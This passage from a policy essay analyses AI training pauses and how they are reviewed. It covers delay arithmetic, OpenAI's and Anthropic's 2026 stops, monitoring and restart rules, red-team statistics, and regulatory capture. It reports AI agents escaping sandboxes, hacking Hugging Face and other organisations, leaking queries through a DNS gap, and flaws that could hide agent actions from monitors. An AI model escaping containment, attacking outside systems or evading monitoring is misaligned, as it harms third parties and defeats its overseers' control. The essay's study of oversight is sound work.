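| Risk from the rival's model | 3% | Above 8% |
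| Rival's chance of leading if the developer trains now | 30% | No figure changes the answer |
| Rival's chance of leading after the delay | 40% | Above 65% |

The decision depends most on the estimated risk of training now, and overestimating it by about a third is enough to reverse the answer. This risk and the risk after the delay together determine how much safer the delay makes training. If the delay achieved nothing, the total risk would rise to 2.4%, and the developer would have given up part of its lead for no benefit. Reviewers should therefore question the developer hardest about how it will use the time, even though arguments about delay tend to focus on the rival.

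Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the important dangers. He thinks researchers can learn a lot from today's models about how training goes wrong, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. A developer that wants credit for a two-month delay should be at least as specific about how it would use the time.

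The rival may also respond to the delay. If it rushes to take the lead and its risk rises from 3% to 4%, the total risk is 2.2% and most of the gain disappears. If it uses the time to reduce its risk to 2%, the total falls to 1.4%.

Delay also postpones whatever good the model would do. Carlsmith estimates that about 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. Under the extreme assumption that the new model would immediately prevent all these deaths, a two-month delay would result in the deaths of 0.125% of the population. If the catastrophe in the example would kill everybody, the delay reduces expected deaths by 0.5% of the population. It is therefore still worthwhile, although the highest acceptable chance of the rival leading falls from 65% to about 59%.

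The result changes if all the catastrophe risks are ten times smaller, because the delay would then save only 0.05%, less than it loses. But no single model is likely to end death. If the model would prevent 1% of deaths, waiting two months would lose about 0.001%, and the delay would again save more than it loses. The lost benefits therefore matter most when the risk is small and the expected benefits are very large.

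For longer delays, the decision also depends on the analyst's values. Carlsmith describes an analysis in which Nick Bostrom counts only people alive today and concludes that delays of more than a few years would generally harm them. Carlsmith, who also gives weight to future generations, thinks a well-coordinated world would accept at least a few years of delay and perhaps many more.

### "Others will build it anyway"

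The most common argument against stopping is that it hands the lead to less careful developers. On this view, a company cautious enough to stop is the one that people worried about AI should want in the lead. If it stops alone, its rivals will build similar models a little later with weaker safeguards, and it will lose revenue and influence it could have used to improve the industry. According to Fudan University's summary of a 2026 report, a single laboratory that paused would fall behind without achieving its wider safety aims.

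Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post about Anthropic's delay, gave rough numbers for the argument against stopping alone. If things have about an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly and only 60% when someone else does, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely.

The worked example supports this in the case of quitting. If a developer quits, the rival is certain to lead, and the total risk rises from 2.3% to 3%. With Dearnaley's figures and an even race, quitting would raise the risk from 30% to 40%. But the argument against quitting does not rule out every delay. With the same figures, a delay that cut the careful developer's risk from 20% to 15% and raised the rival's chance of leading from 50% to 55% would lower the total risk to about 29%.

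How much a delay helps rivals depends on its length. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, two months of progress would let a rival do about 19% more with the same chips. A rival with a tenth of the leader's computing would need a little over two years to catch up with a leader that had stopped completely. The estimate predates AI doing much of the research, so rivals may now close the gap faster.

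The argument also depends on the rival being more dangerous, and every developer can believe that about the others. If the rival's model in the worked example also carried a 2% risk, it wouldn't matter for safety which developer led, and a delay would cut the total risk from 2% to 1.4%. The developer most confident in its own caution will be the last to stop, which is another case of the unilateralist's curse. Reviewers should ask for evidence about the rival, such as its published safety tests and known incidents, and someone other than the developer should estimate the rival's risk.

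Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable." Regulations change what companies can profitably do, and Karpf doubts that the company winning the race should set its pace. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the race as unavoidable, though it doesn't prove that rivals will slow down soon, and a reviewer judging a single training run has to take the current rules as given.

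A careful company that loses the lead may also lose less influence than it fears. In his November essay, Amodei says that Anthropic tries to start a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy good practices to compete for staff and customers. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He believes this strategy works best for the leading company, but acknowledges that it also works from behind and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he thinks spreading them does little to make up for speeding up the race.

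Competition with China is the hardest argument against delay to dismiss. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to slow China down and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Carlsmith thinks people worried about AI safety have often been too unwilling to admit that the trade-off is real. Both can be right, depending on how long the delay is. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. One six-week delay would use up only part of that, but several in a year could use up all of it. Reviewers should therefore count earlier delays when they estimate how much another would reduce the lead.

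An agreement to pause together would remove much of this difficulty. Until there is one, reviewers should weigh the argument about rivals as one factor in the decision. The argument depends on how likely the rival is to lead and how dangerous its model would be, and the developer should have to support both claims with evidence.

### Putting the decision in writing

A written decision lets people who weren't in the room carry it out, and makes it harder for anyone to change the reasons later. The invented case below shows what a short one might contain.

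| Part | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The exact plan and the alternatives | May the developer start a run of 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations on 1 March, start later, or train a smaller model? |
| Evidence | What members saw, and what they asked for but did not receive | Forecasts for hacking and biology, and a security test in which testers copied the weights. No trial runs for biology |
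| Dissent | The vote and the minority's reasons | Four to one for a delay. One member thought the rival too likely to take the lead |
| Reasons | The ground for the decision, the estimates behind it and who had the burden of proof | Security is inadequate. Members expect the delay to halve the risk, and the developer has not shown otherwise |
| Restart conditions | The results that would allow work to begin, and who judges them | Outside testers spend two weeks trying to copy the weights and fail |
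| Review date | When members will meet again, and what happens if the evidence is late | 1 May. If the tests are unfinished, the delay continues for one month and the directors receive an explanation |

The question should include the date the run would otherwise have started. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later training stages anyway. A dated plan written before the decision would show whether a delay had changed anything.

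Members who disagree should say what evidence would change their minds. The dissenter in the example might accept a longer delay if the rival's model turned out to be further away than expected, and the majority might reconsider if the rival announced a launch. Members should also record their numerical estimates, even rough ones, so that later members can compare them with what happened and learn whose judgement to trust.

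The decision should also state what happens if nobody acts by the review date. If work resumes automatically, the developer can wait, but if the delay continues automatically, the review body can in effect refuse the project without a vote by never meeting. The example extends the delay by only a month and requires an explanation to the directors, so that both sides have a reason to finish on time.

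## Carrying out a stop and deciding when to restart

A written decision to stop a project has no effect until somebody stops the right jobs on the developer's computers and keeps them stopped. OpenAI and Anthropic both had to do this in 2026. OpenAI had to do it twice because its repairs after the first failure didn't prevent a second.

### OpenAI's first stop

On 20 July 2026 OpenAI discovered that hundreds of its AI agents were attacking Hugging Face. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agents had hacked their way out of a *sandbox*, a closed-off computing environment for tests. OpenAI first cut off some *inference*, which means running a model to produce output. It stopped inference for frontier models on its research computers in any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access.

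OpenAI then paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It announced the pause on 18 August, but Kahn dates the start to late July. Staff used the time to strengthen the research environments, extend the monitoring, and attack their own defences to find weaknesses (*red-teaming*).

Meanwhile, OpenAI was testing Astra. On the night of 6 August, after several days of test results and expert assessments, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High, IT Brief New Zealand reported. Only work on Astra that met stricter security rules continued. On 18 August, a "significant number" of *workloads*, or computing jobs, were still on hold.

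OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune. That is only partly convincing, because the company cut off inference immediately after the break-in, and if the RL pause began in late July, the conclusion about Astra came too late to have caused the pause. But Astra may well explain why the rules became stricter in August.

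OpenAI also put off the largest RL run it had ever planned. The Inquirer quoted Altman as explaining that the company had always promised to act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". OpenAI first wanted to use smaller runs to study the model's behaviour, check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment.

OpenAI later confirmed in *Path to Astra* that it had paused certain frontier training, including some of Astra's. The August statement set no score for the smaller runs to reach, so outsiders can't tell how strong their results had to be before the large run could begin.

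### OpenAI's second stop

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model was working on an information-search task without internet access. It could still use a DNS resolver, which looks up the numerical address behind a website's name. The model used a gap in OpenAI's filtering of these look-ups to send questions to a public chatbot.

The leak seems trivial compared with an attack on another company, but it showed that a model could still get messages out a month after OpenAI announced its new defences. OpenAI suspended training, evaluations and any use of its most capable models with tools, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The company disclosed the suspension on 25 September and resumed training on 1 October. The stop therefore lasted between six and eleven days, depending on how soon after the escape it began.

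OpenAI described the restart condition in two ways. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". In its technical report, OpenAI promised to confirm that it had closed the gap and to do more red-teaming. The second version is better because somebody else could check whether OpenAI had done those things, but not whether it felt confident.

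For the red-teaming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before restarting, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI also barred internet access during frontier training. It resumed RL training and internal use of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The public learned of the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened.

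### Anthropic's pause and its delay

Axios reported that when OpenAI announced its first stop, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for one. About two weeks later, around 1 September, Anthropic disclosed a pause of several weeks. By September it had also admitted that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the companies' temporary changes of pace a good first step. But he told Fortune (2026) that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", as well as serious preventative controls, which still seemed to be missing. The escape at OpenAI less than three weeks later supports his point about controls.

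In its other stop, Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run from November to January, which Amodei announced on 30 November. According to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), he stressed that the decision was proactive.

Anthropic was "proactive" in the sense that it acted before this particular model could go wrong. But it had already seen its own models break into other people's systems that summer, and had watched OpenAI stop twice. A developer without that experience might find it much harder to justify six idle weeks to its investors.

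### The stops compared

| Stop | What stopped | What continued | Stated reason | Length | Restart condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's RL pause | RL training on its latest models intended for deployment | Smaller-scale training and some other research | Safeguards had to keep up with the models' abilities | Two weeks from late July | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring |
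| OpenAI's restrictions on Astra | Astra workloads that fell short of new security rules | Astra workloads that met them | Possible Critical hacking ability | Different for each workload | Moving the workload to a secure environment |
| OpenAI's hold on its largest RL run | A run that had not begun | Smaller runs and tests | Need for more evidence of alignment | Still on hold on 18 August | Checked safeguards and more evidence of alignment |
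| OpenAI's September pause | Training, evaluations and tool use with its most capable models | Work with less capable models | The escape of 20 September | Six to eleven days, ending on 1 October | A closed gap and more red-teaming |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Pretraining of its next model | Safety and security work | A higher standard for the next generation | At least six weeks, from November to January | Better weight security and alignment |

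Only Anthropic's delay came before pretraining, so Anthropic could improve its security before it had a new model to protect. In all of OpenAI's stops, the weights already existed, so OpenAI had to protect them from theft while training was paused.

The stops also had different causes. A break-in and an escape led to OpenAI's RL pause and its September pause, while test results led to the restrictions on Astra, which had not attacked anybody.

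It is unclear who ordered any of these measures. In its August statement OpenAI wrote only that "we" had slowed down, and Amodei used the same word for the pretraining delay. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for AI that improves itself, told the public that inference would stay off in September, but may not have made that decision. Unless the decision-maker is named, nobody can later ask them why work restarted when it did.

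The companies have also given few figures for the cost. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" in August, but by 1 September it was telling reporters that Astra would come out "soon", with its strongest hacking abilities reserved for a few partners, according to Fortune (2026). The delay to Astra seems to have been modest. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

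Some of the slowdown continues after a restart. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors. If a run consisted entirely of inference and OpenAI added no chips, ten weeks of work would take twelve. Permanent monitoring could therefore delay a single long run by as much as the two-week pause did, which gives managers a reason to reduce the monitoring once public attention has moved on.

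### Finding everything that has to stop

The people carrying out a stop need a list of what is running before they begin. OpenAI sorted its workloads by whether they could execute code or reach the internet, how capable the model was, and whether the work involved Astra or hacking. These criteria are sensible because staff can check them without predicting what a model will do.

The list of jobs has to be complete. Before August, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier RL runs, which it considered the riskiest, and did not monitor all the training and inference that used tools. A list based on the monitoring system would have missed some jobs. It is safer to start from records of which chips are in use and make each team account for the ones it is using.

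OpenAI has since built a central system for this. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes how the system connects every research inference workload and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system goes down, the models stop too. A stop mechanism should fail this way, because otherwise a dangerous job could keep running after a fault, including one caused by a model.

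Cutting off inference also halts an RL run, because the model learns from its own attempts and can't make them without inference. It would not necessarily halt pretraining, in which the model learns from existing text. A developer that wants to stop pretraining midway also needs a switch for the training job itself.

Before pretraining, the list should also cover preparations such as chip bookings, trial runs and data processing. If these all continue during a delay, the developer may start late but with a better plan, and finish nearly on time. That could be acceptable if the delay is meant to improve security before the weights exist. If it is meant to give society more time, the decision should also limit preparations or set an earliest date for finishing the model.

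### The 30-minute rule

Most alerts during training are less clear-cut than an attack on another company, so staff need a rule for what to do while they are unsure. OpenAI's rule, published in August, begins with small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. The detectors pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects something worrying.

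If the system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Those teams have 30 minutes to prove that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to continue. An engineer who suspects a false alarm but can't show it has to pause, which removes the temptation to wait for more evidence. The word "expected" is a weakness because three teams get the page, and each may assume that another will act. One named person on each shift should have the duty to pause the job, and nobody should need a manager's permission to pause it.

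The escape on 20 September was an early test of these arrangements. OpenAI's system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but acknowledging the alert did not stop the run. An automatic shutdown should have followed but failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the pause came about two hours late.

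A switch that works in 35 seconds would fix the mechanical failure but would not shorten the time people take to decide. That time matters because agents work fast. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds can take 180 actions in half an hour, and a hundred such agents can take 18,000.

The alternative is to pause immediately and investigate afterwards. Suppose a run produces ten false alarms a week and staff need half an hour to clear each one. Pausing the whole run each time would stop work for five hours, or about 3% of the week. Pausing only the agents involved would interrupt far less work. For the most serious alerts, this seems a small loss, provided the detectors are good enough to keep false alarms near that rate.

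### What may continue

Stopping all work would defeat part of the purpose of a stop, which is to give the developer time for safety research, because that research may require running the model. But safety work can be dangerous too. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and the September escape also happened while a model was working on a test task. A stop that exempted evaluations would not have prevented either incident.

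OpenAI found a reasonable compromise in August. It moved safety and alignment workloads to the new secure environments first, but still required them to meet the new rules. A review body could write a similar provision into its decision, as in this invented example for a pause in an RL run.

| Workload | During the stop | When it may resume |
|---|---|---|
| The main RL run | Stops, and staff save the latest copy of the weights | Last, after a new go/no-go decision |
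| Alignment tests in which the model uses tools | Stop | First, once red-teamers have attacked the new sandbox and failed to get out |
| Study of the saved weights without letting the model act | Continues on isolated computers | No restart needed |
| A smaller RL run to test a new safeguard | Stops if the model is above a set level of ability | After the alignment tests, with a limit on its size |
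| Service to customers using an older model | Continues | No restart needed, but its safety needs a separate check |

Some of these entries would be contentious. A research team could call almost any training run a test of safeguards, so the decision should limit the size of such runs and the tasks in them.

Moving staff to safety work is another sign of how a developer is using the time, and both companies appear to have done it. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety in August. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley says that Anthropic has moved a significant number of researchers from improving its models' abilities to alignment and safety.

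The people transferred need skills that fit the problem. An expert in RL may be useful for alignment but unable to find a gap in DNS filtering, so a developer that needs better security may have to hire engineers or a specialist firm. People also take time to become productive in a new field, and six weeks is short. If they all return to their old teams when training restarts, the developer may lose much of what it gained.

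### Restarting one workload at a time

After the July break-in, OpenAI first restored a limited, more secure way for models to run code. It then reviewed the workloads one by one. Some resumed under the new controls, while others needed further changes. Restarting in stages limits the damage if a repair is inadequate, and the early workloads provide evidence about the later ones.

The drawback of restarting jobs separately is that no single moment marks the end of the stop. Managers can restart so many small jobs that restarting the large one seems like a formality. A review body should therefore require separate approval for the largest run, regardless of which other jobs have restarted.

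OpenAI followed a similar sequence earlier in 2026 with a model for very long tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that the company's tests had not covered, so OpenAI paused access to it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how staff turned the failures into new evaluations, improved the model's alignment, began to monitor whole sequences of actions, and gave users more control. They then restored limited access. Turning each failure into a test is good practice because reviewers can check whether the original problem is gone and run the same test on every later model.

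Testing for the last failure is not enough. OpenAI spent weeks on isolation after July, and the September model got out through a different gap. A restart condition should describe the result the developer needs, such as "no agent can send a message outside the sandbox by any route", because a list of repairs covers only the problems people have thought of.

"More red-teaming" is also incomplete as a condition, because the developer meets it by testing, whatever the tests find. When red-teamers do find flaws, as OpenAI's agents did, reviewers need to know how many are left. Two teams working separately can give a rough estimate:

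total flaws ≈ (flaws team A found × flaws team B found) ÷ flaws both found

If one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams are likely to miss the flaws that are hardest to find. The estimate will be especially low if both teams consist of copies of the same AI model, because they would tend to look in the same places.

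Red-team tests that find no escapes also have limits as evidence. If red-teamers make *n* attempts to escape and all of them fail, they can be about 95% confident that the chance of success per attempt is below 3 ÷ *n*, which is 1% after 300 failures. But a large RL run might involve a million attempts at tasks, and if even one in 10,000 led to an escape, there would be 100 escapes. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in a million, testers would need 3 million attempts without a success.

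Developers can reduce that burden with separate layers of defence. OpenAI says it designed its new network controls so that breaking into one workload or service does not by itself give access to the internet. Testers could check this by giving an agent full access to the first layer and seeing whether the second still blocks it. If each of two layers fails less than once in a thousand attempts, and their failures are independent, an agent will get through both less than once in a million. Showing that each layer meets this rate takes about 3,000 attempts per layer without a failure. Testers also need to check that the failures are independent, because one forgotten route, such as a DNS resolver, may bypass both layers.

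Someone outside the team that made the repairs should confirm that the repairs work. On 22 October, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research disclosed several vulnerabilities from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. Reuters reported that OpenAI had told the groups it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this. Training had resumed three weeks before the disclosure. The repairs may be excellent, but a review body should have asked METR and Redwood to repeat their attacks before it let the runs restart.

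Reviewers should ask whether somebody has written each repair and installed it on the computers that will do the training. During its September red-teaming, for example, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that attackers could have used to run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in the source code in February, without realising that it was a security problem, but they had not released a new version, so users were still exposed.

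Anthropic's restart condition is the least specific of the five in the comparison. In the passage announcing the delay, Amodei says weight security and alignment need to improve. He names a month, January, but no result that would show they had improved enough. The danger is that Anthropic restarts because January has come and the chips are ready, whether or not security and alignment are good enough. The phrase "at least six weeks" leaves Anthropic free to wait longer, and a published test would make it easier to tell whether it should.

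### Has anyone cancelled a model?

No frontier developer appears to have publicly cancelled a model outright over safety. The closest case is the research model that escaped in September. TechSpot reported that OpenAI decided not to resume training that model and to start a new run with better alignment.

That ended one training run but not the project, since OpenAI still planned to build a replacement. The decision was still sensible, because a model that has learned to work around restrictions may keep doing so after engineers close the gap it used, and more training could teach it to hide the behavior. Starting again takes more computing time but avoids building on weights that may have this problem. The developer still has to decide what to do with the old weights, which may be useful for research but could be stolen.

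On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision about releasing an existing model rather than a cancellation. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against the danger of unauthorised actions.

The lack of cancellations might mean that delays and repairs have been enough, that companies find it too hard to give up a model they have paid for, or that they drop projects quietly at the planning stage. A developer could publish the number of large runs it has refused without revealing technical details.

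### A delay or a natural gap?

A company can announce a pause when it has little to pause. After a pretraining run ends, staff usually have weeks of reinforcement learning and testing to do, and may not be ready to start another run. A reader raised this doubt about Anthropic, asking whether its delay might be "safety-washing".

Another reader replied that Amodei had made the claim so publicly that an employee would probably expose it if it were false. That makes an outright lie less likely. But if Anthropic really had moved the start date, employees would have little to expose, even if the six weeks had barely set the company back because its staff were busy anyway.

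The most useful evidence would be the training schedule from before the decision. If Anthropic had booked chips and planned to begin in November, the delay is real, whatever its staff did instead. Without that schedule, an investigator could compare the gap between runs with earlier gaps. Suppose a developer usually waits nine weeks between pretraining runs, and its new run starts on 15 January. If the last run finished on 1 October, the gap is about fifteen weeks, six more than usual. If it finished on 13 November, the gap is the usual nine weeks, and the announcement probably changed nothing.

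Records of chip use would help show how much progress the company gave up by delaying. If it moved the chips meant for pretraining to security tests and alignment experiments, it gave up progress for safety. It gave up less if it used them for RL runs that made the current model more capable. Those runs wouldn't prove that the delay was fake, but the safety work would be stronger evidence that the company had used the time as it promised.

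Dearnaley suggests that OpenAI's safety problems slowed it by about as much as Anthropic's delay. OpenAI's two general pauses total 20 to 25 days, against at least 42 for Anthropic, but that total excludes the hold on the largest run and the Astra workloads that waited longer. To measure the real delay, an investigator would need to know when OpenAI had originally planned to start the largest run.

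## Recognising and preventing capture

A review body is *captured* when it serves those it reviews instead of its stated purpose. A captured body can still meet on schedule and keep careful minutes while approving whatever the developer wants. From outside, almost any bad approval can look like capture, so reviewers and their critics need a way to tell capture from an honest mistake.

### What counts as proof

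Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a demanding test for claims about government regulators. Anyone alleging capture should show three things:

- what the public interest requires, in terms definite enough for someone to prove them wrong
- that policy has shifted away from the public interest and towards the industry
- that the industry intended this, and did enough to cause an appreciable part of the shift

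They proposed the test because scholars had accepted much weaker evidence. In an often-quoted letter of 1892, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to fight the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney predicted that the commission would take "the business and railroad view of things" as it aged. The letter shows what one interested lawyer expected, but not what the commission did. Some economists have looked at who gained from a rule and inferred that the winners had arranged it. Every rule benefits somebody, so anyone using this method will find capture everywhere. Even for airline regulation, perhaps the best-documented American case, there is some doubt about how much the airlines caused.

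Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that the laws a regulator enforces can serve as a proxy for the public interest. A company committee's charter can serve the same purpose if it is specific. If the charter says outside testers must try to steal the weights before a run starts, anyone can check whether the committee followed that rule, whereas "promoting responsible AI" is too vague to show whether the committee has drifted from it.

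Intent is the hardest part to prove, and Carpenter and Moss accept that their test will miss some real cases. A high standard of proof makes sense before accusing people or abolishing a review body. Repairing one requires less proof, because a steady shift towards the developer needs correcting whatever caused it. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, in which regulation is still better than none, from strong capture, in which the public would be better off scrapping or replacing it. A training review that rarely refuses anything may be worth repairing if it forces the developer to write down its forecasts, but may be worse than no review if its approval only reassures investors.

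Some lapses are probably just errors. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. Skipping the monitoring saved computing power, but that doesn't show anyone wanted the model unwatched. A pattern of errors is more informative than a single one. If a body's forecasts of danger were equally likely to be too high or too low, ten in a row would be too low by chance about once in a thousand times. Even such a run could have an innocent cause, because people get used to risks.

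### Challenger and the habit of accepting damage

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped past the O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of its booster rockets. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that the launch was a disastrous mistake rather than misconduct. The usual explanation had been that NASA managers, under pressure to keep to their schedule, knowingly overrode the engineers.

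Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights. Each time, they worked out the cause and tried to fix it, for example with heat-resistant putty, and the shuttle kept returning safely. NASA came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. People depart from a standard, nothing terrible happens, and the departure gradually becomes the standard. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005) adds that Vaughan also attributed the disaster to knowledge staying within separate groups and people explaining away test results they didn't like.

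The shuttle's earlier successful flights were much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle launch, after 24 flights without such a disaster. A shuttle with a 4% chance of disaster on every flight would survive 24 flights about 38% of the time (0.96²⁴).

On the evening before the Challenger launch, 34 people in three places joined a conference call to discuss the forecast low of 22°F (about -5.5°C), according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous flight. NASA officials challenged their evidence. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, overruled their engineers and recommended the launch. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval, so a manager in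 Utah signed it.

Thiokol normally had to show that its boosters were ready to fly. Roger Boisjoly, one of its engineers, told the presidential commission on the accident that this time they had to prove beyond doubt that launching was unsafe. Robert Lund, the vice president who changed his recommendation, said he realised only days later that the burden of proof had switched, which nobody had announced or approved.

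The engineers couldn't meet the new standard because they had seen damage on one of the warmest flights as well as the coldest. But they had compared only flights with damage. When the commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights with joints at 63°F or below, and on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven damaged ones. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence because the dividing line was chosen after the results were known, but the pattern was in the existing records.

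A critic of Vaughan could reply that managers who put the crew first would have listened to the engineers who knew the seals best, however little data they had. This disagreement matters a great deal for assigning blame but less for designing a review, because requiring Thiokol to prove the boosters were ready would have stopped the launch whichever explanation is right. AI reviewers face a similar temptation to accept a known risk when a model escapes, staff repair the gap and no disaster follows. They can resist this by listing every exception they accept and comparing each new plan with the original standard instead of the last plan they approved.

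### Six routes to capture

| Route | Sign | Countermeasure | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and dismissal | Members who refuse projects leave, and their successors refuse fewer | Fixed terms, with early dismissal only for stated misconduct | A poor member is also hard to remove |
| Funding | The body loses money, staff or computing after an unwelcome decision | A separate budget, set several years ahead | Somebody still decides the next budget |
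| Control of information | Members see only the project team's summaries | Direct access to logs, test results and staff | Members may need the team to explain the data |
| Narrowed scope | More projects count as exempt each year | The body defines the exemptions and checks a random sample | Members may stray into matters they don't understand |
| Time pressure | Papers arrive just before a fixed launch date | A minimum review period and published dissent | Members may soften or exaggerate what they write for the public |
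| Rewriting a rule before it binds | A rule loosens as a project approaches it | A notice period, with the old rule covering projects already planned | Useful changes also have to wait |

A suspicious career move is weak evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss mention a telecommunications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote in several decisions that favoured the industry, and just over a year later became a vice president of a company the commission regulated. The company may have been rewarding those votes, or it may have hired someone who already shared its views. Resignations are ambiguous too. Axios reported that by August 2026 OpenAI had lost its heads of ethics and safety systems and two other people who had led safety or alignment work. A better test is whether their successors ever refuse anything. In September, Saachi Jain, who now heads safety systems, publicly explained why OpenAI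 had held back a model, which is encouraging.

Fixed terms slow down any attempt to pack a committee. If five members serve five-year terms and one term ends each year, a chief executive must wait at least two years for the three vacancies needed to replace a majority. Members hoping for reappointment might still be lenient with the company, so each should serve only once. The drawbacks are that experienced members leave permanently and that someone appointed five years ago may know little about current models.

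Separate funding matters for much the same reason people distrust ethics boards paid by their applicants. Anthropic bars outside reviewers of its Risk Reports from having a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff. It also rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, so a firm that earned 90% of its income from AI developers might still qualify. Internal reviewers need a budget that includes computing power, because they can't test a model without it. Their pay shouldn't include shares that rise in value when a model launches.

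The Challenger commission found that the officials who gave final approval never learned that Thiokol had first advised against launching. Giving reviewers direct access to a project would reduce that danger at an AI developer. Anthropic's public safety goals include central records of all its critical development work, which AI would search for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models (Anthropic, 2026). A review body with its own access to such records could check what the project team told it. But reviewers who used the company's model to search them would be relying on the kind of system they were judging, and reviewers who sat beside the team every day might come to think like the team.

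In May 2025, NPR reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of privacy and social risks. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new or complicated ones, but according to NPR, the documents showed it was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety. Automation could free experts to study the hardest cases, but the team that wants to launch would help determine which cases count as hard through its answers. Random checks of projects exempted from human review would help catch mistakes. If 3% of those projects were in the wrong category, a random sample of 100 would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

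Publishing dissent makes hurried agreement less likely. If Thiokol's engineers had been able to attach a signed objection to the company's recommendation, NASA's senior officials would have had to read it before launching Challenger. A review body could publish its votes and objections after removing technical secrets. The company might respond by appointing people who rarely object, so published dissent works best when members also have fixed terms.

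### Anthropic's pause pledge

A company can change the rule its review body applies without changing the body's members, budget or access. The company makes such changes openly, so its intent is seldom in doubt, but people argue about whether they serve the public. Anthropic has the longest public record of such changes.

In September 2023, Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that are stricter for more dangerous models. The system "implicitly" required the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety work fell behind. Anthropic's *UK AI Safety Summit* stated more plainly that if a model showed certain dangerous abilities, the company would neither deploy it nor train more powerful ones until safeguards were in place.

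The pledge was still in the Anthropic policy of March 2025, but the company had begun to loosen some of the rules around it.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of every three | The short interval led to rushed testing |
| October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided prompts more tests, but not stricter safeguards automatically | The ability, at the level first chosen, didn't require them |
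| March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests by the time the company develops models at the current level | Dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels |
| May 2025 | The ASL-3 security standard no longer covers any sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, so they add little risk |
| February 2026 | No unconditional promise to pause | One company cannot control the overall risk |

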